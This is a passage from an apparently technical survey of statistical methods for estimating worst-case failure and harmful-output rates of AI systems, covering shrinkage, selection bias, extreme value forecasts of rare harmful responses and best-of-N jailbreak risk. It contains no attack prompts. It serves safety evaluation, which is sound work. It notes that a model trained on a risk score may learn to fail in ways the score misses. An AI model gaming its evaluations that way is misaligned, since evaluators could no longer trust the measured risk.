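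In data from 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the error in predicting the right dose for the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average. In another experiment, the measure helped choose between four image classifiers that identified land use from satellite photos. Three of them were 61% accurate on older photos, but one of those three had a much lower worst-case loss. On photos from later years, that classifier was right 56% of the time and the other two 53%.

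The method needs more data than most worst-slice evaluations have. Li and colleagues' simulations use between 1,000 and 256,000 cases. In the running example, the worst 5% would contain only 100 tests, and an estimate of 3.2% would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

### Choosing the next test

Testers can also use early results to decide where more tests would help most. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) does this to find the group on which a classifier is least accurate. A beta distribution describes each group's plausible accuracy. In a method called Thompson sampling, the program draws one random value from each distribution, tests the group with the lowest draw, and updates that group's distribution. Groups with poor results get more tests, but so do groups with few results, because their draws vary more.

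Kher and colleagues apply the idea to repeated outputs from a fixed set of prompts. They estimate the number of prompts on which the system behaves well with more than a chosen probability, such as 95%. Each time, the program picks the prompt whose next output should most reduce the uncertainty about that number. This required 43% to 44% fewer outputs than cycling through all prompts equally on two benchmarks for AI agents, and over 50% fewer on a benchmark that compares two chatbots.

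On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, there was no gain at the 95% threshold. The model refused most of the prompts nearly every time, and confirming a refusal rate above 95% takes many outputs per prompt. At thresholds of 80% or lower, a few outputs were enough to classify most prompts, and the savings were 54% to 84%.

These savings apply to counting reliable prompts, not to finding the worst one. To estimate the worst prompt, Kher and colleagues use an equal number of outputs per prompt. They found a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one JailbreakBench request less than 2% of the time. But when no prompt stands out, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For example, if 100 prompts each have 50 clean outputs, a separate uniform prior for each prompt still gives a median estimate of about 9% for the highest query risk.

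Given the prior, the updated distribution is the same however the tester chose the prompts or decided to stop. But unlike an e-process, this approach doesn't limit false alarms to 5% of evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine settings, the tool removed 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials and changed the average score very little. But in a simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that choosing items adaptively may invalidate the tool's stopping decisions, so testers shouldn't simply combine it with a method like that of Kher and colleagues.

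When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times as wide and keeps testing for longer. This safeguard for rare events does not apply to scores near 100%, so a safety evaluator who wants it has to score harmful outputs as 1 and safe ones as 0.

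## Can slices borrow information from one another?

In the running example, the slice with three failures in twenty tests has an observed failure rate of 15%. But the other 99 slices fail about 2% of the time on average, so the three failures could easily be bad luck in an ordinary slice. Shrinkage accounts for this by pulling each slice's estimate toward a common value, more strongly when the slice has little data. This usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the slice that a safety evaluator most needs to find.

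### How strongly to shrink

In a two-level model, the slices' failure rates vary around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $A$, and each observed share adds sampling noise with variance $s^2$:

$$p_k \sim N(\mu, A), \qquad \hat p_k \mid p_k \sim N(p_k, s^2)$$

Suppose the tester estimates each rate as $\mu + w(\hat p_k - \mu)$. With a weight of $w = 1$ this is the raw result, and with $w = 0$ every slice gets the same estimate. In between, the estimate keeps a share $w$ of the noise and loses a share $1-w$ of the slice's real difference from the mean, so its mean squared error is

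$$w^2 s^2 + (1-w)^2 A$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w = \frac{A}{A + s^2}$$

This is the same share of real variance, $h^2$, that determined how far the observed worst slice moves back toward the mean when retested. Empirical Bayes methods estimate $\mu$ and $A$ from the test results. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model puts priors on both and averages over the values that fit the data.

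In the running example, nearly all the observed variance is noise, and the true rates have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The weight on a slice's own observed rate is therefore about 3%, which lowers the estimated failure rate for the slice with three failures from 15% to 2.4%.

The beta-binomial model, applied earlier to templates, suits such small counts better than a normal one. With each slice's failure rate drawn from a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, the estimate after $x$ failures in $n$ tests is

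$$\frac{a + x}{a + b + n}$$

The prior has the same effect as adding $a+b$ extra tests, $a$ of them failures, to every slice. The values that best fit the running example are about $a = 18.4$ and $b = 901$, so each slice's estimate combines its twenty real tests with about 919 borrowed ones. The slice with three failures now gets an estimate of 2.3%.

We can't tell from these data how much to borrow, though. The observed counts are only about 1.6 times less likely under a Beta(2, 98) prior, which has a standard deviation between slices of 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.5.

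| Failures in 20 | Raw estimate | Best-fitting prior | Wider prior, Beta(2, 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 15% | 2.3% | 4.2% |

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) addresses this problem by using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of answers. With only these two priors, the range for the observed worst slice would be 2.3% to 4.2%.

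A strong prior can determine the result by itself. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two simulated models that tie on two large tasks. On a third task with 200 questions, model A answers 100 correctly and model B 115. A bootstrap interval for the average difference includes zero, while the paper's beta-binomial model correctly shows that B is better. But the beta-binomial model's prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task, and it already puts A at 50% and B at 52.5%.

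The weight also depends on the noise variance, which the binomial formula can understate. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for AI agents. A model that ignores this extra noise attributes some of it to real differences between slices and shrinks their estimates too little.

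### Why the largest shrunken estimate is too low

Raw estimates are spread too widely, because noise adds to the real differences. Shrunken estimates are spread too narrowly. The two standard deviations are

$$\text{raw:}\quad \sqrt{A + s^2} \;=\; \sqrt{A}\times\sqrt{\frac{A+s^2}{A}}$$

$$\text{shrunken:}\quad w\sqrt{A+s^2} \;=\; \sqrt{A}\times\sqrt{\frac{A}{A+s^2}}$$

The true rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{A}$. The standard deviation of the raw estimates is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{(A+s^2)/A}$, and that of the shrunken estimates is smaller by the same factor. In the running example with the best-fitting prior, the factor is about 7.

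A less extreme case shows what happens to the worst slice. Take 100 slices with an average failure rate of 10%, a true standard deviation of 3 points and 100 tests each, which gives a noise standard deviation of 3 points as well. The weight is then one half. If everything varies normally, the averages over many repetitions are:

| | Standard deviation across slices | Highest of 100 slices |
|---|---|---|
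| Raw estimates | 4.2 points | 20.6% |
| True failure rates | 3.0 points | 17.5% |
| Shrunken estimates | 2.1 points | 15.3% |

The 15.3% matches the average true failure rate of the observed worst slice, one of the quantities asked about in the first section, so shrinkage has removed the winner's curse for that slice. But the true worst slice fails 17.5% of the time on average, 2.2 points more than the largest shrunken estimate, because one of the other 99 slices is usually worse than it looked.

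One remedy is to shrink less, using a weight of $\sqrt{w}$ instead of $w$. The estimates then have the same spread as the true rates, and their average maximum is also 17.5%. Estimates for individual slices become less accurate, with the typical error rising from 2.1 to 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the raw results. Thomas Louis proposed estimates of this kind in 1984, matching the spread of the set as well as its mean. In 1998 Wei Shen and Louis proposed estimating the whole distribution of true rates, taking as many evenly spaced quantiles as there are slices, and assigning them to the slices in order of expected rank. Both methods better estimate how bad the worst slices are, but the slice with the highest estimate may not be the true worst, and its estimate is too high on average.

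A tester who needs only the worst failure rate, and not which slice has it, can use the posterior distribution of the maximum. To compute it, the tester draws a failure rate for each of the hundred slices from that slice's updated distribution, records the highest, and repeats this thousands of times. In the running example, the best-fitting prior gives a median of about 3.3% for the true worst rate and a 95% upper limit of about 3.9%. With the wider Beta(2, 98) prior, the median is 6.8% and the limit is 9.4%. The two priors fit the data almost equally well, but their median estimates of the worst rate differ by a factor of about two. A fully Bayesian model would average over such priors, but the data contain so little information that its estimate would depend heavily on the prior it gives to $A$.

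### Does a Bayesian estimate need a correction for selection?

Many Bayesians say that their estimates for a selected slice don't need the elaborate corrections that the confidence bounds needed. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994, in a passage that *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes, that "no further adjustment for selection is required". A posterior distribution already takes into account all the results, including which slice came out worst, so learning that the tester picked the slice for that reason adds no information. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) points out that this depends on using all the results. An estimate based only on the selected slice's own result can change once we learn that it was the worst.

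Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) agree with Dawid. In *HiBayES*, a UK AI Security Institute framework for analyzing AI evaluations, they write that a hierarchical model needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because it estimates all parameters at once.

Dawid's argument applies to any prior, including bad ones. Suppose a tester gives every slice its own uniform prior. The slice with three failures gets an estimate of 4/22, or 18%, which is higher than the raw 15%. If every slice actually fails 2% of the time, this estimate is nine times too high, yet under Dawid's argument it needs no correction. Under a uniform prior, half of all slices are expected to fail more than half the time. If failure rates really were distributed that way, slices with three failures in twenty tests would have an average failure rate of 18%. The other 99 slices show that they aren't. So selection does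 no harm when the prior is right, and the dispute is mostly about how often that is.

Bradley Efron's answer in 2011 was to learn the correction from the data. His paper studied Tweedie's formula, which computes the shrunken estimate from the distribution of observed results, without first specifying a prior. For counts of rare failures, an older formula by Herbert Robbins does the same job. If $N_x$ is the number of slices with $x$ failures, a slice with $x$ failures should expect

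$$(x+1)\,\frac{N_{x+1}}{N_x}$$

failures in another test of the same size. In the running example, this gives estimated failure rates of 2.0%, 1.9% and 3.0% for slices with zero, one and two failures. For the slice with three failures it gives 0%, because no slice had four. The method works well where there are many similar results to learn from, and the observed worst slice is the place with the fewest. A beta prior avoids the absurd answer only by assuming a shape for the distribution.

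Even a Bayesian with the right prior must sometimes correct for selection. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), no correction is necessary when the true values and the data are sampled together. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example by Mandel and Rinott, in which a researcher sees an experiment only if it had at least two successes. This selection matters if the success probability stays the same and only the data are redrawn, but not if every experiment has its own success probability.

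Comparing a hundred topics in a safety evaluation is like the first case, since each topic has its own failure rate. Rerunning one topic until the result looks good is like the second. A topic that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all twenty tests in a run, but a developer who does ten runs has a 73% chance of getting at least one clean run. A posterior based on that run alone would be far too optimistic, whatever the prior.

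### When one slice is unlike the rest

A common prior treats slices as exchangeable, meaning that before the test the tester has no reason to expect any particular slice to be worse than another. It also assumes a shape for the distribution of differences between slices, and one slice that fails for a reason the others don't share can violate that assumption.

Suppose the slice with three failures in the running example had six instead, because it truly fails 30% of the time. The counts now vary more than chance predicts, so refitting the beta-binomial model weakens the shrinkage. The slice's estimate is still only about 9%, which is below the ordinary 95% lower bound of 14% from its own twenty tests. The outlier also distorts the other estimates. Slices with two failures rise from 2.2% to about 4%, although their test results haven't changed.

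A slice can also be bad without standing out. If the system fails 8% of the time on forged prescriptions but its tests on that topic show no failures, the estimated failure rate under the original prior is 2.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 2.8%. The exact upper bound from the topic's own tests is 13.9%.

In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in simulated drug trials. Each of the 1,000 trials had 1,000 patients in 25 overlapping subgroups, and the drug worked in every subgroup except one. The table gives the bias in the log hazard ratio, which is zero when the drug has no effect. A positive bias makes the drug look worse than it is.

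| Shrinkage | Bias, worst-looking subgroup | 95% intervals that are correct | Bias, subgroup where the drug fails | 95% intervals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.29 | 81% | 0.00 | 95% |
| Normal prior, weak | +0.11 | 91% | −0.09 | 93% |
| Normal prior, medium | +0.03 | 92% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Normal prior, strong | −0.06 | 93% | −0.22 | 82% |
| Horseshoe prior, strong | −0.08 | 89% | −0.24 | 73% |

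Medium shrinkage nearly eliminated the bias for the subgroup that looked worst. With shrinkage, the worst-looking subgroup was the truly bad one in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% without it. But all the shrinkage methods understated the problem in the truly bad subgroup. In the most extreme case, a useless drug appeared to cut the risk by about 21%. The horseshoe prior has heavy tails that should exempt a few unusual subgroups from shrinkage, yet its bias here was among the largest.

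Wolbers and colleagues found that shrinkage could reverse a conclusion in a real trial of a lymphoma treatment. The raw hazard ratio for low-risk patients was 1.17, which suggests harm, though its interval was wide. The shrunken estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 depending on the prior, all suggesting benefit. Because that subgroup had so few events, the shrunken estimates may well be closer to the truth. But the data can't rule out that these patients respond differently, and the prior obscures that possibility.

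A strong prior can easily go unnoticed when data is plentiful, as an example from the HiBayES framework shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. These results differ by 1.8 on the log-odds scale, while the prior was set for differences of around 0.1. The thousands of questions outweighed the prior, but with only twenty tests per slice, the same prior would pull the estimates for nearly all slices together. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, in tests of AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than bootstrap estimates. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a strong wrong prior also gives stable results.

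### Borrowing from similar slices

A tester can pull each slice's estimate toward a prediction based on what is known about that slice, instead of toward a shared mean. Fogliato and colleagues use a regression to predict a language model's accuracy on each topic from features such as the model's confidence and the text of the questions. They then average the prediction with the topic's own result, giving the topic's result the weight $A/(A+s^2)$. Here $A$ measures how far the true values typically lie from the predictions, so a poor regression has little influence.

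They tested this on four small language models and a range of question-answering datasets, most of which had about 40 to 200 groups of questions. They drew a small sample, computed the estimates, compared them with results on the full dataset, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the combined estimates had 30% lower squared error than the raw results and 20% lower than the regression alone. When every group had exactly twenty questions, the median reduction compared with the raw results was 16%. The regression alone was slightly worse than the raw results with twenty questions per group and much worse with fifty.

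The question texts added little to the predictions. Most of the benefit came from knowing which model was answering and how confident it was. Borrowing therefore worked mainly because each model performed similarly across many topics, which an evaluator looking for an exception can't assume.

Fairness researchers have tried similar methods on small demographic groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients and divided them into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Eight groups had fewer than ten patients. Their regression has a term for each attribute and one for each group, and a penalty that pulls the terms toward zero unless the data support them. Over 20 samples, its estimates were much more accurate than the raw results in groups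 of 25 or fewer. Simpler shrinkage methods did about as well overall. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in how often the system missed patients who needed care, and rightly attributed this to small samples rather than equal performance.

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build the relations between groups into the prior. In an evaluation divided by topic and language, their model would be:

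$$\text{slice rate} = \text{overall level} + \text{topic effect} + \text{language effect} + \text{slice effect}$$

The method estimates from the data how much each kind of effect varies. If the system does badly on many topics in Amharic, an Amharic slice with few tests gets a higher estimated failure rate, even if the system passed them all. Shrinkage toward a single overall mean would miss this pattern. The method can also use summary results from other customers of the same AI system. When Khodak and colleagues tested an income classifier on 50 US states and territories, doing so halved the typical error compared with the raw results and helped in all but two.

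They warn that shrinkage biases results toward less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. The additive model reduces this risk when a failure affects a whole topic or language, but it helps little when the failure occurs only in one combination of topic and language, such as forged prescriptions in Amharic.

Borrowing can also appear to help because of how a study simulates its data. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, estimated the average math scores of small ethnic groups in US states, using a simulated population in which the true averages were known. They compared a standard hierarchical model, which shrinks heavily, with a more flexible one that borrows less when states differ. When the states were similar, the standard model had an average error of 7 points in groups with at most three students, compared with 19 points for the flexible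 model. Yavuz and Kaplan describe this advantage as "largely by construction", because the simulation had placed the true averages of those groups near the overall mean. They wouldn't expect the same advantage where small groups truly differ.

The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average only 72% of the time when the states were similar, and 50% when they were not. For Asian students in Alaska, the figure was 2%. The flexible model's intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both settings.

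### Intervals that are right on average

Shrinkage makes ordinary error bars misleading because it adds a bias that differs from slice to slice. A shrunken estimate has noise with standard deviation $ws$ and a bias of $(1-w)(\mu - p_k)$. The tester doesn't know the bias of any particular slice but can estimate its typical size. Measured in units of the noise, the average squared bias is

$$\frac{(1-w)^2 A}{w^2 s^2} = \frac{s^2}{A}$$

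Robust empirical Bayes intervals, which Fogliato and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, widen the error bar to allow for this. They replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one large enough for any distribution of true rates, bell-shaped or not, that has the estimated variance and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy its tails are). The reasoning resembles Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 5% of any distribution can lie more than about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiments, the intervals were on average 20% narrower than those based on each group's results alone, and most had at least 90% coverage.

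That coverage is an average over slices. A robust empirical Bayes interval may be wrong every time for a few slices, as long as it is right often enough for the others, whereas an exact bound for one slice is correct at least 95% of the time whatever that slice's failure rate. Suppose a method's intervals always cover the true failure rates for the 99 topics that fail 2% of the time but never cover the rate for forged prescriptions, which fail 8% of the time. The average coverage is 99%, above the 95% target, but the coverage for the true worst slice is zero.

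The slices that such intervals miss are also likely to be the ones that matter, because shrinkage biases estimates most for slices far from the mean. Fogliato and colleagues warn against using these intervals to test hypotheses about individual groups, and say that an evaluator who cares about only some of the groups shouldn't aim for the lowest average error. To make a promise about the worst slice, a tester who doesn't trust the prior has to go back to the largest of the ordinary exact bounds, which is 34.4% in the running example.

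## Can the worst untested case be extrapolated from the tested ones?

The methods described so far estimate failure rates for slices that the tester can sample. But users of a popular AI system send millions of prompts, and the worst of those will almost certainly be worse than the worst of 2,000 test prompts. The tester can estimate how much worse using extreme value theory, the mathematics of how maxima and tails behave. The tester measures how quickly the highest risks rise as prompts get rarer, and assumes the trend continues.

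The results in the running example are too coarse to extrapolate from. Each test gave only a pass or a failure, so the 1,960 passes all look alike, even if some prompts came close to producing harm and others never would. The tester needs a finer score for each prompt, such as its query risk.

### Three kinds of tail

The central limit theorem describes averages, and the similar Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes maxima. If the highest of $n$ independent draws, shifted and rescaled as $n$ grows, has a distribution that settles into a stable shape, that shape belongs to one of three families. The Weibull family covers quantities with a hard upper limit. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, where the probability of extreme values falls slowly, as a power of their size. The Gumbel family covers cases in between, including the normal and exponential distributions.

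A related result describes all the values above a high threshold $u$, so it uses more of the data than the maximum alone. The amount $y$ by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$, the tail index, sets the shape. A negative index means that the tail has an upper limit, and a positive one means that it is heavy. At zero the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail. Solving for $y$ shows how far above the threshold a value lies if it is $r$ times rarer than the threshold itself:

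$$y = \sigma\,\frac{r^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}$$

| Tail index | Excess when 100 times rarer | Excess when 10,000 times rarer | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 15.1 | none |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | none |

The excesses are in units of $\sigma$. Tails with indices of 0 and 0.1 look fairly similar for cases 100 times rarer than the threshold, but not for cases 10,000 times rarer.

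### A forecast from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this theory to forecast the highest query risk among $n$ future prompts. A query risk can't exceed 100%, so they first convert each risk $p$ into a score that has no upper limit:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A risk of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, a risk of 10% has a score of −0.83, and a risk of 90% has a score of 2.25. The forecast then takes five steps:

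1. Measure the query risk of each of $m$ test prompts and convert it to a score.
2. Rank the scores. For the $i$-th highest, estimate the share of all prompts that score at least as high as $i/(m+1)$.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, $\log(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
4. Set the share to $1/n$ and solve for the score, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$.
5. Convert the score back into a risk, $p_n = \exp(-\exp(-\psi_n))$.

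Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts about forged prescriptions, and the ten highest query risks are 0.75%, 0.44%, 0.31%, 0.24%, 0.20%, 0.17%, 0.14%, 0.13%, 0.11% and 0.10%. If the tester sampled only one output per prompt, these ten would show a failure in fewer than 3% of tests. The line through their scores has $a = -6.69$ and $b = -17.53$, so for 100,000 future prompts

$$\psi_n = -\frac{11.51 - 17.53}{-6.69} = -0.90, \qquad p_n = \exp(-e^{0.90}) \approx 8.6\%$$

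The same line gives 3.1% for 10,000 prompts and about 18% for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p_n$ by 1.41, so Jones and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law.

Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have a tail index of zero. Jones and colleagues justify this by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls linearly with the logarithm of computing effort. They expect a similar line here because searching more prompts for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it isn't a proof, and the theorem about maxima allows two other families of distributions.

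### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each prompt they computed the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, without sampling noise, but the probability doesn't include other wordings of the same answer. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

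The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, which assumes that $-\log p$ is log-normally distributed. Its forecast was too low 72% of the time, because most of the prompts provide little information about the extremes.

The straight-line forecast's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for the log-normal fit. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average was still 1.7, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In absolute terms, the errors averaged less than two percentage points because most of the risks were tiny. Increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the straight-line forecast's typical error from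 a factor of about 100 to about 22, but hardly helped the log-normal fit.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a higher success rate, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten of the actual value. It compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how such forecasts could fail, because many lakes have a deeper layer where the temperature drops suddenly, which shallow measurements could miss.

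In a smaller experiment closer to what a safety evaluator wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. They then forecast the highest risk of such an output among up to 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average (0.17 orders of magnitude), compared with a factor of three for simply reporting the highest risk in the test set. When no evaluation prompt had a risk above 50% but a later one did, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four.

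The total risk across all prompts is sometimes more useful to know than the highest risk of any single prompt. If 100,000 prompts each have a query risk of 0.01%, at least one harmful answer is almost certain. The method can forecast this total risk by combining the measured risks of ordinary prompts with the extrapolated risks of rare ones. Its forecasts from 1,000 evaluation prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

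### How the winner's curse returns

The forecast uses the ten prompts with the highest measured risks. If the tester measures risk by sampling outputs, some of the ten will be there by luck. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same query risk of 0.1%, and the tester samples 100 outputs from each. About five prompts will show two or more failures and about ninety will show one, so the top ten will typically be five prompts measured at 2% and five at 1%. The line through those ten points forecasts a highest risk of 18% among 100,000 prompts, although the true highest risk is 0.1%.

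The selection has done more harm here than it would in an ordinary ranking, because the line is fitted to the noise as if it were a trend and then extrapolated. Sampling new outputs for the ten selected prompts would remove the exaggeration from their measured risks, though 100 outputs are far too few to measure a risk of 0.1%. More efficient ways of measuring small query risks would also improve the forecast by reducing the noise.

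Even with exact measurements, the forecast depends on which prompts the tester happens to draw. In the forged-prescription example, the riskiest prompt had a query risk of 0.75% and the next one 0.44%. If the scores have an exponential tail with the fitted slope, the 90% range for the riskiest prompt, given the other nine, is 0.46% to 3.1%. Changing only that number moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 5.7% to 38%.

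The forecasts are also biased upward. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the ranks used in the forecast understate how rare the top prompts are. Measured on a log scale, the riskiest of 1,000 random prompts is on average a one-in-1,800 prompt, but the method treats it as one in 1,001. The error is only about 5% for the tenth-riskiest prompt, so the line rises too fast. In one of their examples, with 44 test prompts and 891 later ones, the average forecast matched the highest score expected from a deployment 2.7 times larger. An error of that size would turn 8.6% into about 12% in the forged-prescription example. This bias would also explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and increasingly so for longer extrapolations.

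Other choices of rank can remove the average bias but not the scatter, which remains even if the tail is perfectly straight. Fitting the line to more than ten scores usually reduces the scatter, but it also includes lower scores from more ordinary prompts, where the line may bend.

A forecast that is too high on average can still be far too low when the worst prompts are of a kind that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works very well. A test of 1,000 prompts will miss that kind of prompt 90% of the time, while 100,000 future prompts will include about ten. When the test misses them, its scores come only from ordinary prompts, and extrapolating from those scores can't predict how much higher the trick would score.

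Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one of the larger errors, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error of the forecast. To keep the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, their main method blocks the parts of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. On toxic WildChat prompts,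 a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The approach needs many scored prompts during training, so it makes most sense for a developer who expects to need many such forecasts later. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may learn to fail in ways that the score doesn't measure.

### Can the tail index be measured instead of assumed?

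Estimating the tail index $\xi$ from the data, instead of assuming it is zero, leaves far too much uncertainty for a long extrapolation. With $k$ values above the threshold, the standard error is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, which is about 0.3 for ten values. In the forged-prescription example, with the scale unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.1% if the tail index is −0.3, 8.6% if it is zero, and 80% if it is 0.3.

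Luca Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculated how much data a reliable comparison would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between the tail indices of two models at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$k \ge \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

values above the threshold. With $\xi$ near zero and $\Delta = 0.10$, that is about 1,570 values. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, only one prompt in twenty exceeds it, so the tester needs 31,400 prompts per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

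Zhou tested four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on up to 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for measuring how often models continue them with toxic text. A classifier gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Zhou asked whether two models with the same average toxicity, and the same average over their worst tenth, could still have different tail indices. Zhou set the criteria for a positive answer before the main runs, and three apparent findings did not meet them.

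A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared a model with a version of itself whose inputs contained random noise. The estimated tail indices were 0.69 and 0.97, a gap of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the gap shrank to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 values above the threshold, so the standard error of the gap was about 0.26, nearly as large as the gap itself. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the generalized Pareto distribution, but that test checks the shape of the curve, not whether there is enough data to estimate its index.

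The cap on the scores led to another false finding. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four models had estimated tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. But a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy tail in this sense. Many of Mistral Nemo's most toxic texts scored just below 1, and its estimate flipped from 1.21 to −1.01 when Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile. Zhou then converted each score $s$ to $\log(s/(1-s))$, which has no upper limit. After the conversion, all four estimates at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0, and the distribution fitted all four models.

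The tail index therefore depends on the score as much as on the model. If a score has an exponential tail, exponentiating it produces a score with a heavy tail, although both contain the same information and rank the prompts identically. Jones and colleagues also had to choose a scale, and the untested prompts may not continue the straight line that the tested prompts form on it.

The last apparent finding depended on the choice of threshold. After the conversion, one pair of models met all the other criteria at the 97th percentile, with a difference of 0.139, but not at any of the four other thresholds. A tester who tried several thresholds and reported the best result would have published this one. In the final comparison, only one of the six pairs had similar enough averages to qualify, and the tail indices of its two models didn't clearly differ.

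Luca Zhou's study covers one set of prompts and four models, and the generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit the tails at all under a second way of scoring the texts. Zhou doesn't conclude that tail indices are useless for evaluating language models. But if thousands of prompts aren't enough to tell two tails apart, a hundred slices with twenty tests each won't be enough either.

### More attempts instead of more prompts

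A tester can also extrapolate to many repeated attempts at the same harmful requests, rather than to new prompts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict the share of requests that will succeed at least once in $N$ attempts.

Their method, SABER, applies the beta-binomial model to requests, with a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution for each request's probability $\theta$ of succeeding on any one attempt. A request survives $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that have still not succeeded:

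$$\mathrm{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, the surviving share therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts. The tester estimates $\alpha$ from the number of successes per request in a small test of $n$ attempts, and then extends the observed surviving share:

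$$\text{share surviving } N \text{ attempts} \;\approx\; \text{share surviving } n \text{ attempts} \times \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

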